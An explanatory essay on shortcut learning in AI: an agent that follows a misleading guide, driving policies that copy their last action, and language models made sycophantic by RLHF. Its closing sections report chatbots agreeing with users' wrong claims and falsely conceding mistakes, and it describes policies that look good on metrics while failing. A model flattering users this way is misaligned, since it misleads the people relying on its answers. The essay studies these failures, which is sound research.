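The comparison with Adaptive is loose, since Feng and colleagues corrupted the advisors' answers rather than reversing the meaning of a cue. Their system's memory also learns over a long stream of questions, whereas Adaptive starts afresh every ten. When they removed the option to work alone and kept only the weighting of advisors, accuracy on the harder tasks eventually fell below the model's unaided score, because knowing which advisor to trust most was not enough when none was reliable.

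## An agent that follows its guide, even a wrong one

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that DeepMind researchers built to study cultural transmission, the passing of knowledge from one individual to another. People do this when they copy a recipe from television or follow a tour leader. The agent learned to follow a guide, and when the researchers replaced the guide with one that went to the wrong places, the agent went there too. Unlike Feng and colleagues' system, it could not go back to working alone when its guide became unreliable.

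The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. It earns a point for each sphere it enters in the correct order and loses a point for each one it enters out of order. The first sphere always earns a point. The order is a cycle, chosen at random for each task, and going round it in reverse counts as correct too. Nothing in the landscape reveals the order. With *n* spheres, the chance of guessing it is

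$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!},$$

which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

The agent can find the order by trying different sequences, since it receives its past rewards as an input, or by watching an expert bot, a scripted player that knows the order and walks the cycle where the agent can see it. Following the bot earns no reward, because the reward depends only on which spheres the agent enters.

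### Learning to follow and to remember

When the researchers trained agents without an expert to watch, without a memory, or without an extra training objective called the attention loss, those agents failed to solve even part of the task.

The attention loss trains a second output of the agent's network to predict, from the contents of its memory, where the bot is relative to the agent. Training reduces the distance between the predicted and true positions, and the loss is zero when the agent is alone. The loss does not reward the agent for staying near the bot, but it encourages the memory to represent the bot's position, which the agent needs in order to follow it. Bhoopchand and colleagues later found individual units in the network that signalled whether the expert was present.

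*Expert dropout* teaches the agent to remember. During training, the expert bot appears and disappears at random within an episode, and while it is hidden, the agent can keep scoring reliably only by remembering the order. An agent trained without dropout followed the bot well but could not continue once the bot had left. The full agent carried on alone for several stretches of 900 steps.

To measure how much the agent gains from the expert, the researchers defined a cultural transmission score,

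$$CT=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E},$$

where *E* is the expert's own score and the three *A* terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, for the first half only, and not at all. An agent that can only follow has scores of about *E*, *E*/2 and 0, which gives a CT of 0.75. One that also remembers perfectly has a CT of 1. One that doesn't need the expert has a CT near 0.

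In a small, flat world with four spheres, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, approached 1 as it learned to remember, and then fell towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. By then the agent had learned to test sequences for itself and run the correct one more efficiently than the expert bot. On this easy task, more training ended the agent's dependence on the expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that learns from others, so they used a procedure that makes the tasks harder as the agent improves. This kept CT between about 0.75 and 0.85 for their best agent, which continued to need the expert.

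CT can't show whether an agent would follow a bad guide. Every expert in the calculation is correct, so an agent that follows anyone scores the same as one that follows only reliable guides. The training tasks had the same gap, because they varied the bot's speed and how often it disappeared, but not whether it was right. Of the four ways to corrupt a cue, the agent had practised with removal but never with inversion.

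### Replacing the expert

Shah and colleagues took the trained agent, switched off the dropout and gave it new partners, including a bot that moved at random and an *anti-expert* that always headed for an incorrect next sphere. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds in worlds of 32 by 32 metres, each with obstacles and five spheres. The paper's companion web page, *cultural transmission videos*, describes the outcomes.

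| Partner | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Follows it | About as good as the expert |
| Random bot | Follows it | About the same as random movement |
| None | Has nobody to follow | About the same as with the random bot |
| Anti-expert | Follows it | Far worse than a random policy |

The agent did poorly without a partner because dropout had only taught it to cope after an expert left. In training, an expert had always been present for part of the episode before dropping out, so the agent had learned to expect one at the start.

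Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen the agent follow bad guides, though they illustrate this with single episodes. In one, the bot walked a wrong route for the first half of the episode and then vanished, and the agent kept walking that route alone. In another, the bot walked the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent switched too, abandoning a route that had been earning points.

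The agent coped much better with a clumsy guide. The researchers added random noise to the expert bot's movements, which the agent had not encountered in training. With up to 30% noise, the agent could still work out the route and remember it. Even at 50%, it succeeded while the bot was there by following it. This shows only that the agent tolerates an inaccurate path through the right spheres, though a reader could easily conclude that it doesn't need a good guide.

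The agent also copied the expert's direction round the cycle, although both directions earned the same reward. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the same direction as the expert's.

The agent received each penalty as an input, so it could have detected that something was wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues find its failure unsurprising because it had trained only with near-perfect experts. With such an expert, a penalty would almost always mean that the agent had strayed, and the best response would be to return to following the bot. If the agent learned this response, more penalties would make it follow more closely. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

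Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) write in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that they did not design this behaviour. A forum post by the same team, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, adds that it took "no coaxing at all", whereas the grid world with monsters needed a good deal of adjustment before it gave clean results. This makes the case more convincing than a purpose-built demonstration. But the attention loss and the schedule of harder tasks in the original training both favoured following, and without the attention loss the agent didn't learn to use the expert. The case therefore provides little evidence about how often an agent would become this dependent if it were simply trained alongside a competent guide.

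### Competent and incompetent failure

Shah and colleagues also broke the agent in a different way, by turning its observations upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They report that an agent that does nothing or acts randomly usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, so this kind of failure does little harm.

An agent that follows the anti-expert loses far more points because it can still navigate. It loses points only by entering wrong spheres, and reaching many of them takes skill. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that an expert bot averaged 23.5 points in one five-sphere game on flat, open ground, which means that it entered about that many spheres. An agent that entered as many spheres behind an anti-expert would gain one point for the first and lose one for each of the others, finishing more than 20 points below zero. A slower or clumsier follower would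 lose less.

An incompetent failure is also easier to notice than a competent one. Someone watching the flipped agent would see at once that it was stuck. The agent following the anti-expert moves smoothly around obstacles from sphere to sphere, so an observer who doesn't know the correct order can only tell from the score that something is wrong.

Shah and colleagues classify the anti-expert case as goal misgeneralization, which by their definition requires that the agent still be capable of the intended task. They count an agent as capable if a little tuning would let it do the task well. The evidence that this agent was capable is mixed. It can clearly navigate and imitate, but without a partner it did no better than with a random bot, so it may not have known how to discover the order for itself. The agent in the small, flat world did learn to experiment, but in a separate training run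 on a much easier task.

The episode in which the bot switched routes halfway fits the definition better. By then the agent had followed the correct route for 900 steps, and in other episodes it had continued such a route alone. It could have kept scoring, but it followed the bot instead.

### How many bad guides does training need?

A small example with made-up payoffs shows why training with good guides gives the agent no reason to be careful. Suppose that following earns +10 with an expert and −10 with an anti-expert, while ignoring the partner and exploring always earns +6. If a share *q* of the training episodes has a bad guide, an agent that always follows earns on average

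$$10(1-q)-10q=10-20q.$$

This equals 6 when *q* is 0.2. Always following beats always exploring when bad guides appear in fewer than 20% of episodes, even though following a bad guide scores 16 points less than exploring.

A third policy could follow the guide at first and switch to exploring after a few penalties. If it lost two points finding out that a guide was bad, it would earn +10 with an expert and +4 with an anti-expert.

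| Share of bad guides | Always follow | Always explore | Follow, then switch after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 6 | 9.94 |
| 10% | 8 | 6 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 6 | 6 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 100% | −10 | 6 | 4 |

*Average points per episode, calculated from the assumed payoffs.*

With no bad guides, the careful policy and the blind one earn the same reward. The careful policy earns more as soon as any bad guides appear, well before the 20% mark. When one guide in a hundred is bad, it earns only 0.14 points more per episode. A learning algorithm may not detect so small a difference, especially if the careful policy is harder to learn.

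The example also assumes that the agent can explore well, but the real agent did poorly alone. If exploring earned 0 instead of 6, always following would still be the better of the two simple policies until half of all guides were bad. An agent that hasn't learned to manage alone gains less by abandoning a bad guide, so training needs more bad guides to discourage blind following.

### Training with varied partners

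Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training the agent with many kinds of partner, including noisy experts and experts whose objectives differ from the agent's. They expect this to produce *selective social learning*, in which the agent decides whom to learn from and when to explore instead. This is a hypothesis, and they did not train such an agent. Shah and colleagues repeat the suggestion but tested the general idea of more varied training in a different environment.

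That environment was CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The player starts at the left end of the level, and in the standard version the coin is always at the right end. An agent trained on this version learned to run to the end. When Shah and colleagues moved the coin to the middle of the level, the agent typically ignored it. Making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's score, which suggests the agent had been collecting misplaced coins only by accident.

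They then trained agents with the coin in varying positions. An agent that had seen the coin only in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level. This is encouraging because training didn't have to include every position used in the test.

The result only partly applies to guides. In most of the training levels, the coin was a short way before the end, so an agent that ran straight to the end regularly risked missing it. The experiment doesn't show that a few exceptions among thousands of ordinary levels would have been enough. The CoinRun agent also had an easier lesson to learn, since it only had to go to a coin it could see. An agent with a bad guide has to recognise that the guide is wrong and then find the correct order by trial and error.

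The order of training may also matter. In Bhoopchand and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to experiment only after they had learned to follow. If half the guides were bad from the start, an agent might never find following worthwhile, and so might never learn to manage alone. Starting with good guides and adding bad ones later would avoid this, but nobody has tried it with this agent.

Shah and colleagues raise a broader objection: designers must foresee the kinds of variety that will matter, and they often fail to do so even in image classification. One system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays was more likely to report the disease in images from hospitals with sicker patients. Guides can also vary in many ways. An agent trained with experts and anti-experts might learn to judge its partner by the first few spheres, which would leave it vulnerable to a guide that starts well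 and goes wrong later. It might also learn to avoid whatever sphere a bad guide chooses, and then do badly with a guide that is wrong only half the time.

They also discuss an approach that relies less on foresight. A designer could train several models that all fit the training data and ask a human to decide whenever the models disagree. A model that follows the bot and a model that pursues the correct order would disagree soon after the anti-expert's first mistake. But this works only if at least one of the models has learned the intended goal, and a system that requires unanimous agreement may ask a human too often to be useful.

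Several experiments since 2025 have tested agents with misleading sources, but those sources gave suggestions or answers instead of walking a route. Asmar and Kochenderfer, like Feng and colleagues, gave their agents a built-in method for judging a source, so neither experiment shows whether an agent would learn to be selective from reward alone.

Ancone and Chen's project comes closest to the proposed remedy, because their agents learned from reward with both good and bad advisors. But this variety alone did not produce selective trust. Heuristic trained with the same advisors as Adaptive, but without the forced early test or the rescue bonus, and it barely used the advisors' records.

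The sphere world might be more favourable to selective learning. Under the plain reward, Ancone and Chen's agents gained almost nothing from knowing how reliable an advisor was, whereas an agent that follows a bad guide in the sphere world loses a whole point at almost every sphere. It also sees each penalty immediately, without having to risk a special test. But Ancone and Chen's agents always had a fairly reliable answer of their own to fall back on. The agent in the sphere world would have to learn to explore before it could benefit much from distrusting its guide.

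## Driving policies that repeat the last action

The agent in the sphere world followed a bot that it could see. A driving policy can learn to repeat the last action of a driver who appears only in its training recordings. On the road that driver is absent, so the policy repeats its own last action instead.

The usual way to train such a policy is *behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning. An expert, either a person or a program, drives while a computer records the observation *o* and the expert's action *a* at each moment *t*. Training then adjusts the policy π to predict the expert's actions, typically by minimising the average squared error

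$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\big(\pi(\tilde{o}_t)-a_t\big)^2,$$

where õ is the current observation, often together with several earlier ones. The policy earns no reward for driving well. It only has to match the recording.

Earlier observations are useful to a driving policy because a single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. But a network can also work out from two successive images what the expert has just done. Drivers rarely change what they are doing from one frame to the next, so the last action predicts the next one very well. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named the resulting failure the *copycat problem*. The policy recovers the expert's previous action from the history and repeats it. When the policy itself is driving, the previous action is its own, so it is agreeing with itself rather than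 with the expert.

### Why copying scores well

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, each marked "brake" or "drive", and in 950 of them the expert does the same as in the frame before. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right 95% of the time. It scores about the same on recordings left out of training, because the expert drives the same way in those. Now suppose the policy takes over a car waiting at a red light. Its last action was "brake", so it brakes in every frame that follows, and the car stays stopped after the light turns green.

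| Policy | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy when the action changes | When the light turns green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last action | 95% | 0% | Never starts |
| Repeats, but catches one change in five | 96% | 20% | Stays stuck four times out of five |
| Reads the road, wrong on a random 8% of frames | 92% | 92% | Starts almost at once |

*Calculated for 1,000 frames with 50 changes of action. The second policy makes no errors on the other 950 frames and has only one chance to catch each change.*

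The policy that chooses each action based on the road makes the most errors on the recordings, but they are brief because it decides again at every frame. A policy that copies its last action is wrong on few frames, but once it misses a change, it keeps repeating the wrong action.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turn this comparison into a condition. Let ε be the share of frames on which the expert's action changes, and let *E* be the prediction error of the imitator that would drive best. Training prefers copying to that imitator when

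$$E>\varepsilon.$$

In the example, 0.08 is greater than 0.05, so copying has the lower error. The condition assumes that the copying policy makes an error of exactly 1 at each change. It also does not rule out a third policy that predicts and drives better than copying, such as one that repeats its last action unless the light changes. Wen and colleagues therefore present the condition as a guide to when copying is likely. Smoother driving lowers ε, while complicated images and noisy demonstrations raise *E*.

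Actions in driving data can change very little from one frame to the next. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured the squared change in steering and acceleration between consecutive frames of CARLA100, a set of 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator. With each control on a scale from −1 to 1, the change was below 0.001 in 68.8% of frames and reached 0.1 in only 9.0%.

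*Open-loop* evaluation scores a policy against recordings, so the policy's output never affects what it observes next. In *closed-loop* evaluation, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road and must handle the results of its own actions. Held-out prediction error is an open-loop measure. It can't reveal copying because the previous action in the held-out recordings is still the expert's, which makes it as reliable a cue as it was in training. Adding more recordings of the same kind doesn't change that.

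The policy can fail even if the traffic and weather don't change. The distribution shift begins when the policy starts driving, whereas in the earlier cases it began when a friend moved away or an anti-expert replaced the guide. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes this as a general limitation of behavioural cloning, because training covers the situations in the demonstrations but not those that the policy's own errors lead to.

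### More information, worse driving

An extra input can make an imitator worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on these images can learn to brake when the light is on. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, but it is an effect of braking, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking. Covering the dashboard forces the policy to use the road. The copycat problem is the most common form of this mistake, which de Haan and colleagues call *causal misidentification* and later work mostly calls causal confusion, after the paper's title.

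They tested it on five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), balancing a one-legged robot (Hopper) and playing three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the previous action as an input. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error. Those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input reduced the held-out error but also lowered the score.

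In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, Wang and colleagues compared driving policies that received the car's past positions with policies that did not.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

*Wang and colleagues' results, as de Haan and colleagues reproduce them.*

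The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better than the policy without it, but drove little more than half as far. The distances are more reliable evidence than the collision counts, which varied widely, with a spread of 5.72 around a mean of 6.49.

Statistics on the recordings alone may not identify the misleading input. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action. The two variables the expert actually used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so the previous action was more informative than one of the real causes. A standard test measures how much information an input adds once the previous state and action are known. Because the current state in this task follows exactly from the previous state and action, all three inputs fell below 0.03 bits, and none of them counted as a cause under the test.

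A policy can also benefit from history and still copy its last action. Wen and colleagues (2020) hid velocities in six simulated robot tasks, so the policy needed two successive observations to judge motion. History improved the reward in five of the six. They then trained a small network to predict each agent's next action from its previous nine. The clone was easier to predict than the expert in every task. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Some clones of the two-legged HalfCheetah never started moving. A robot that has fallen over or stopped is easy to predict whatever the cause, so this measure alone doesn't prove copying. But across the tasks, clones whose actions were unusually predictable tended to earn less of the expert's reward.

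### How researchers removed the shortcut

De Haan and colleagues trained one network with random masks over its inputs, so that it learned a policy for every combination of visible inputs. They then searched for the mask that left only the real causes of the expert's actions visible. In one version of the search, they ran the masked policies in the environment and compared their total rewards. In the other, they asked the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagreed most.

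On MountainCar and Hopper, the first version found the right inputs within tens of episodes. The second needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the learner reaches. DAgger took hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Expert queries did not help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues say this is probably because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. The search also requires a short list of separate variables, and it did not scale to the camera images Wen and colleagues used in 2021.

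**Adversarial removal.** In 2020, Wen and colleagues proposed a method that needs only recordings. One network compresses the history into a code, and a second predicts the next action from it. A third network, the adversary, learns to recover the previous action from the code, while the first learns to prevent this. The previous and next actions are usually the same, so removing all information about the previous one would also remove most of what predicts the next. The adversary therefore receives the next action too, so the first network gains only by removing information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide.

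In Hopper, this raised the held-out error more than tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683. A developer choosing by held-out error would have kept the policy that earned less reward. Also limiting how much information the code could carry raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780.

**Reweighting.** In 2021, Wen and colleagues instead changed the training objective to give more weight to frames where the expert reacted to something, such as a light turning green. To find these frames, they trained a small network to predict the expert's actions from past actions alone and looked for its largest errors. In the example above, doubling the weight of the 50 change frames raises the copying policy's weighted error from 5% to 9.5%, above the 8% of the policy that reads the road. When these frames were given too much weight, some policies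 failed to stay in their lane.

Chuang and colleagues' residual action prediction splits the network into two parts. The first receives the history and learns to predict only the change in action, so training does little to make it store the previous action. The second chooses the action from the current image and the first part's features. A stop-gradient between them prevents the second part's training from changing the first, which could otherwise learn to pass on the previous action.

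The last three methods, and DAgger, met in CARLA's hardest traffic setting.

| Method | 2021, speed supplied | 2021, speed withheld | 2022, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Image history | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| Adversarial removal | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Reweighting | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Residual action prediction | – | – | 52.0 |
| DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 |

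*Successful episodes out of 100, averaged over three training runs, from Wen and colleagues (2021) and Chuang and colleagues (2022).*

History worsened driving only when the policy also received the car's speed. In that case, the current frame held most of what the driver needed, and reweighting only recovered the score of the policy without history. Without the speed, the policy without history did worst, but correcting the copying still helped. Adversarial removal, which had worked well on lists of joint positions, gained little or nothing on images. The same history policy scored 25.7 in one paper and 34.1 in the other, so scores can be reliably compared only within a column.

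In many of the history policy's failures in the 2022 tests, the car stopped for an obstacle and never moved off again, as in the worked example. Chuang and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test on recorded frames. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, then replaced every earlier image with a copy of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The history policy switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases, the reweighted policy in 22.96% and the residual policy in 16.18%. This test detects the shortcut without any driving because it changes the cue itself. It doesn't measure how often the shortcut would leave a car stranded. Freezing the history also changes the apparent motion of other traffic, so some of the stops may have been reasonable.

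### Results since 2025

The problem persists in newer planners. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a closed-loop benchmark from recorded traffic in the Waymo Open Dataset for *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. They kept the first second of each recording and gave the car new destinations, such as a left turn where the original driver had gone straight. This expanded 3,888 scenarios to about 9,096. A policy that only extends its past motion can't reach all the destinations assigned to the same start.

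MTR, a planner trained by imitation, completed 51.0% of the original scenarios and 20.6% of the expanded set. Copying can't explain the whole drop, because MTR doesn't receive the destination and so has no signal that it should turn. Zhou and colleagues therefore also had the car follow whichever of MTR's six predicted paths came closest to the goal, which raised completion to 30.8%. The car got stuck in 44.7% of scenarios, meaning it didn't arrive, crash or leave the road.

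They then combined MTR's learned features with reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress and penalised collisions and leaving the road. Completion rose to 49.6% and the stuck share fell to 1.3%, but collisions rose from 15.6% to 22.3%, and the car left the road in 26.8% of scenarios, up from 8.9%. The combined planner also receives the destination directly, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much of its gain comes from copying less.

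Driving researchers still report that planners rely on the car's own state. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a model can reach competitive driving scores using only the car's status and navigation commands, without looking at the road. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites a planner that lost nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop driving when it received more information about the car's state, and proposes closed-loop reinforcement learning. When *CausalVAD* (2026) corrupted only the speed input of a planner called VAD-tiny, the planning error rose sharply. That result is weaker evidence of a shortcut, since a careful driver also needs to know the car's speed.

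Recent robotics papers diagnose different faults. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding history still often harms robot imitation, but that policies also learn irrelevant patterns over time that are unrelated to past actions. Its remedy is to give the policy a few meaningful past frames instead of the whole history. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found the opposite fault in diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Their successive actions were less closely linked than the expert's, so the paper trained them to predict past actions along with future ones. This is nearly the reverse of the adversarial method, and applying either without first measuring the fault could make it worse. *BPP* found that past-token prediction was effective only on some tasks.

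Dropping history avoids copying but can hurt performance on tasks that require memory. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) tested a robot arm on moving a bag of beans to the opposite plate. The policy π0.5, which acts on the current observation alone, did worse on this task because it had no memory.

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) show that held-out error can mislead even when copying plays no part. They trained simulated robot arms on scripted demonstrations with human-like movements. The policies succeeded far more often at the end of training than when their held-out error was lowest. In another experiment, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely despite an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did much better. Both kinds received only the current state, so neither had past actions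 to copy. Park and Levine offer several explanations, including the build-up of small errors, but don't settle on one.

### What a closed-loop score can hide

A closed-loop test puts the policy in the situations its own actions create, but the simulator has to resemble real driving. Xiaomi compared six versions of its driving policy in a learned simulator and in real cars. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that the versions ranked similarly in both for dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in magnitude. These are the company's own figures, and six versions are a small sample.

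The scoring also has to count standing still as a failure. Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, includes a comfort score. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that across eight models this score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent stationary. A policy that stopped at a red light and never restarted could therefore get an unusually high comfort score.

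Bench2Drive's main score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, and *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes two protocols for calculating it. Under the first, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.70, so a car that finishes its route with two such penalties and no others gets 49%. The second, which most recent papers use, reports slow driving separately and allows more time, so the same car gets 100%. A car that never restarts gets no credit for the rest of its route under either protocol, but under the second, a car that hesitates at every green light and eventually moves can still get a perfect main score.

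## Language models that agree with the user

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to match a user's stated view regardless of whether it is true. Users often say what they believe when they ask a question, so a chatbot usually has a view to match. A driving policy that repeats its last action, by contrast, is matching its own earlier output.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by changing what the user claimed to believe. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even while admitting to being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user questioned a correct answer without giving a reason, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also asked for analyses of 15 famous poems, each credited to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated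 the user's error, and lack of knowledge can't explain this because the researchers had first checked that every assistant could name the real poet.

### From raters' choices to a reward

The usual explanation for sycophancy is the way developers train chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, even when the user is wrong.

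The most common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer *y* to answer *y′* depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, the reward model has to score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

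Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then used these features to predict the rater's choice with 71.3% accuracy. With the other features held constant, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed the probability that an answer would be chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

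False answers are harder to reject when they are well written. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that endorsed them, keeping the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, were also less reliable on harder misconceptions. Because each false answer was the best of thousands, these rates show what strong optimisation might find and don't measure how raters respond to ordinary answers.

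A larger study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), finds a weaker preference for agreement in three datasets of human comparisons at Meta. A language model graded how far each answer endorsed the user's claim, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred answer agrees less | Gap |
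|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

*Results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The gap is in percentage points.*

The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared answers in a project on diverse values.

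These results are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues, who estimated the effect of matching the user's beliefs with other qualities held constant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the answers without that adjustment. Both found a modest preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, but the newer study makes it hard to argue that raters simply like flattery. Raters may instead reward agreement for good reasons, because most users in the data are right, and still teach the model that agreement itself is good.

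### When agreeing is the winning rule

A made-up example shows how this could happen even with perfect raters. Suppose 1,000 users each ask a factual question and state their own answer. The users are right 90% of the time, the model alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Training rewards only correct answers.

| Policy | Correct out of 1,000 | When the user is right (900) | When the user is wrong (100) | Correct out of 1,000 if only half of users are right |
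|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 900 | 900 | 0 | 500 |
| Ignores the user | 800 | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Agrees unless confident that the user is wrong | 940 | 880 | 60 | 789 |

*Calculated from the assumed accuracies. The third policy overrules the user in 60 of the 80 cases where only the model is right, and in 20 of the 180 where only the user is right.*

Always agreeing scores higher than ignoring the user, so training that compares only these two policies will favour agreement. A model that always agrees gets all 100 questions wrong on which the user is wrong. If it later serves people who are right only half the time, perhaps because they ask about things that confuse them, its score falls from 900 to 500. In this case, the model learns the agreement shortcut from a sound reward. It can also learn the shortcut from a faulty reward, when raters favour agreement for its own sake.

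Deferring to the user is often reasonable, so not every case is a failure. In the example, exactly one of the user and the model is right on 260 questions, and it is the user on 180 of them. If these accuracies were the only information available, the model would do best to defer every time. Some claims are also about things only the user can know, such as their own symptoms or preferences.

But a language model can also examine the question. The third policy does this and beats always agreeing, although it still sides with the user most of the time. How often a model agrees is therefore weak evidence of whether it relies on a shortcut. A better test is whether it agrees less often when the user is wrong. The policy that always agrees fails this test because it agrees just as often when the user is wrong as when the user is right.

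### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

The 60% preference in the earlier example was slight, and the measured preferences are modest too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. They start from the standard RLHF objective, which rewards high scores but penalises the new policy for moving away from the base model, the version that exists before this training:

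$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\right).$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the base model's. The penalty strength τ sets the cost of moving. (Shapira and colleagues use β for 1/τ, so their β grows as the penalty weakens.) The best possible policy under this objective is

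$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the average of the exponential term over the base model's answers and makes the probabilities sum to 1. In other words, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score.

Now let *A* equal 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *A* under the new policy is the share of answers that agree. From the formula, that share is the base model's average of *A* times the weight, divided by *Z*. Subtracting the original share gives

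$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[A\,e^{r/\tau}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{r/\tau}\right]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(A,\,e^{r/\tau}\right)}{Z}.$$

Since *Z* is always positive, agreement rises exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponential weight under the base model, that is, when the base model's answers that agree with the user have a higher average weight than those that don't.

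Suppose the user is wrong, the base model agrees 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/τ).

| Penalty strength τ | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
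| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 96% |

*Calculated from the assumed preference and base rate.*

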